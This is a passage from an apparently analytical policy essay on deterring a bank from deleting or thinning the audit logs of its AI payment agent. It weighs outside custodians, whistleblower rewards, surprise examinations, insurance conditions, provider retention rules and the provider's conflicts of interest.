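If an outside custodian holds a full copy of the log, the bank gains almost nothing by destroying its own. For every session the custodian holds, `r` is close to 1, so any total penalty above $10 million is enough to deter deletion. Comparing the two copies also reveals alterations. But the bank still decides what it sends, so a custodian doesn't help if the log omits overruled warnings from the start.

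The custodian might also lose the records or give in to pressure from the bank, its customer. In a note on the law of lost evidence, Chao, a law student at Washington University in St. Louis, identifies losses by third parties and duties to preserve evidence before a lawsuit as areas needing reform. Until the law is clearer, the contract should say how long the custodian must keep the records and require it to tell the supervisor if the bank asks for early deletion.

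Separation of duties inside the bank prevents one person acting alone from destroying the log. It can also raise `d`, because anyone who has to take part might report the plan. If each of five participants independently has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is `1 - 0.9^5`, or 41%. The necessary penalty then falls from $73 million to about $20 million. In a real bank, the five may have the same boss and fear losing their jobs, so the true chance could be much closer to 10%.

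Sanchirico suggests exploiting the weakness of such groups. If employees secretly keep copies in the hope of making a deal with prosecutors, a company gains less by destroying its own. Rewards strengthen this effect. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in successful cases with penalties above $1 million, so a $20 million penalty could earn an administrator $2 million to $6 million. The programme covers violations of securities law, which would include a broker's missing records but perhaps not a bank's supplier payments. EU law protects whistleblowers from retaliation but does not require that they be rewarded.

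The Ranbaxy case shows that one insider can expose false records that inspectors would find hard to detect. We know less about how many insiders would have spoken up without a reward, or how many stayed silent despite one. Rewards also work better against destroying logs than against recording little in the first place, since an employee may see nothing wrong with a logging setting that hasn't changed for years.

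Surprise checks leave a company little time to repair its log before the examiner sees it, but they are a poor way to find a particular omission. An examiner who checks 12 randomly chosen days a year has about a 3% chance of picking the day of a single deleted session. She can leave payment matching to software that covers every day, and use her visits to check the retention settings, try to open old sessions and question staff.

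Sanchirico's account of human limits is useful for the interviews. Keeping a detailed false story consistent takes a lot of preparation, and he would make that preparation less useful by letting the questioner use notes but not the person answering. An administrator who invented a software failure might remember the agreed time but not which alerts it supposedly set off or whom he called first. Honest people forget such details too, so the examiner should treat a contradiction as a reason to check other records.

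### Insurance and loss of model access

An insurer could agree to cover losses from the bank's agent only if the bank can produce a complete log. Suppose the policy leaves the bank to pay $2 million of the $10 million liability. If the bank can't produce the log, the insurer refuses the claim and the bank pays the $3 million that other evidence proves. Destroying the log therefore costs the bank more than keeping it, even if nobody proves that the bank destroyed it.

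Insurers already enforce security conditions. In 2022, Travelers went to court to cancel a cyber policy because the customer had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the customer agreed to the cancellation. But insurance often excludes regulators' fines and deliberate wrongdoing, which may be the largest part of `L`. Generous cover could also make the bank less careful about the agent itself, and an insurer might use a harmless gap in the logs to avoid paying an honest claim.

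A provider can stop serving a customer that stops keeping records. Anthropic already does this for its most capable models. Each workspace, a section of a customer's account with its own settings and keys, must have either 30-day retention or an approved alternative such as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Otherwise, its requests to those models fail, according to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*. Only an administrator or owner can change the retention setting, and a workspace that uses customer-managed keys can't turn retention off again.

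In the model, this adds a penalty that doesn't depend on an investigator. The bank's agent handles 2,000 invoices a day, so staff would notice within minutes if it stopped. But Anthropic's check applies to the store Anthropic uses to detect misuse, and the bank could turn off its own audit log while keeping that store running.

The bank can apply the same idea to the audit log by having its gateway block each payment until write-once storage confirms it has saved the event. An accidental logging failure would then stop payments instead of leaving a gap in the log. Managers could still remove the check, but they would have to change a control that the supervisor knows about, and the gateway's configuration history would show when they did.

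### Cost, confidentiality and concentration of data

In *Reconsidering Spoliation*, Adams (2012) says companies keep far too much electronic data, at "staggering financial costs", when they fear sanctions but don't know what will trigger them. The 2015 rule later reduced the risk for companies that lose records by accident, but a vague new penalty for "incomplete" agent logs could bring the problem back.

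The bank would spend about $20 a month on storage, and more on the people who run the checks and the lawyers who review records before production. A short list of required events and a fixed retention period would limit both staff and legal costs. Small companies would still pay more in proportion to their size, so it makes sense to reserve custodians and daily reconciliation for agents that can do serious damage, such as one that releases payments.

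Confidentiality is a stronger objection to custodians. Each custodian is another vendor holding sensitive data, and Anthropic's customers wanted to avoid adding vendors because of the notices and contract changes involved. Encryption reduces the danger if the custodian stores the files and a different party, such as the audit firm, holds the second key, but the notices and contract changes are still needed. It is riskier for employees to take copies home, because a laptop full of invoices can be stolen. A whistleblower could instead give the session numbers and the date of the deletion to the supervisor, which could then demand the records.

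If one custodian held the logs of 50 banks, a single break-in could expose all of them, and a single failure could leave 50 supervisory requests unanswered. Using several custodians would limit the damage from each incident but give thieves more places to attack. Most companies can avoid choosing between these risks by giving an outsider only checkpoints, though the outsider would then hold no backup copy of the logs.

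### The provider's conflict of interest

A provider that cuts off a customer for poor logging loses that customer's revenue. Metz noted that Anthropic had warned its June retention rule risked this kind of loss if competitors did not follow. OpenAI instead presented its own system as a way to keep offering zero data retention (ZDR).

Anthropic's conduct is evidence both for and against trusting a provider to enforce such a rule. It imposed the June rule despite the risk, but less than three months later it offered eligible customers temporary ZDR on two of the affected models, before the replacement system was ready. It still kept the 30-day requirement in the public beta that opened in November. The pressure has probably grown since September, because Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19 and its managers now have to explain lost sales to public shareholders.

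Providers have more reason to act against dangerous customers than against customers who delete logs. A cyberattack carried out with Claude could bring Anthropic lawsuits, new laws and a loss of trust. But a bank that deletes evidence of forged invoices does Anthropic little harm, and neither company's monitoring system checks for missing payment records. If the agent paid the invoices because the model misread them, the provider might even prefer that the log be deleted.

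An automatic rule, such as rejecting requests when log retention is off, reduces the provider's conflict of interest because no account manager has to decide whether to offend a large customer. The rule would be more reliable if every provider applied it, since a bank could not avoid it by switching to another provider's model. Providers could also publish how many customers they cut off and how many exceptions they grant.

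The bank's supervisor is better placed than the provider to enforce audit logging because it sells the bank nothing. It could order the bank to suspend the payment agent until logging resumed, then use the provider's usage totals to check that the agent's requests had stopped.
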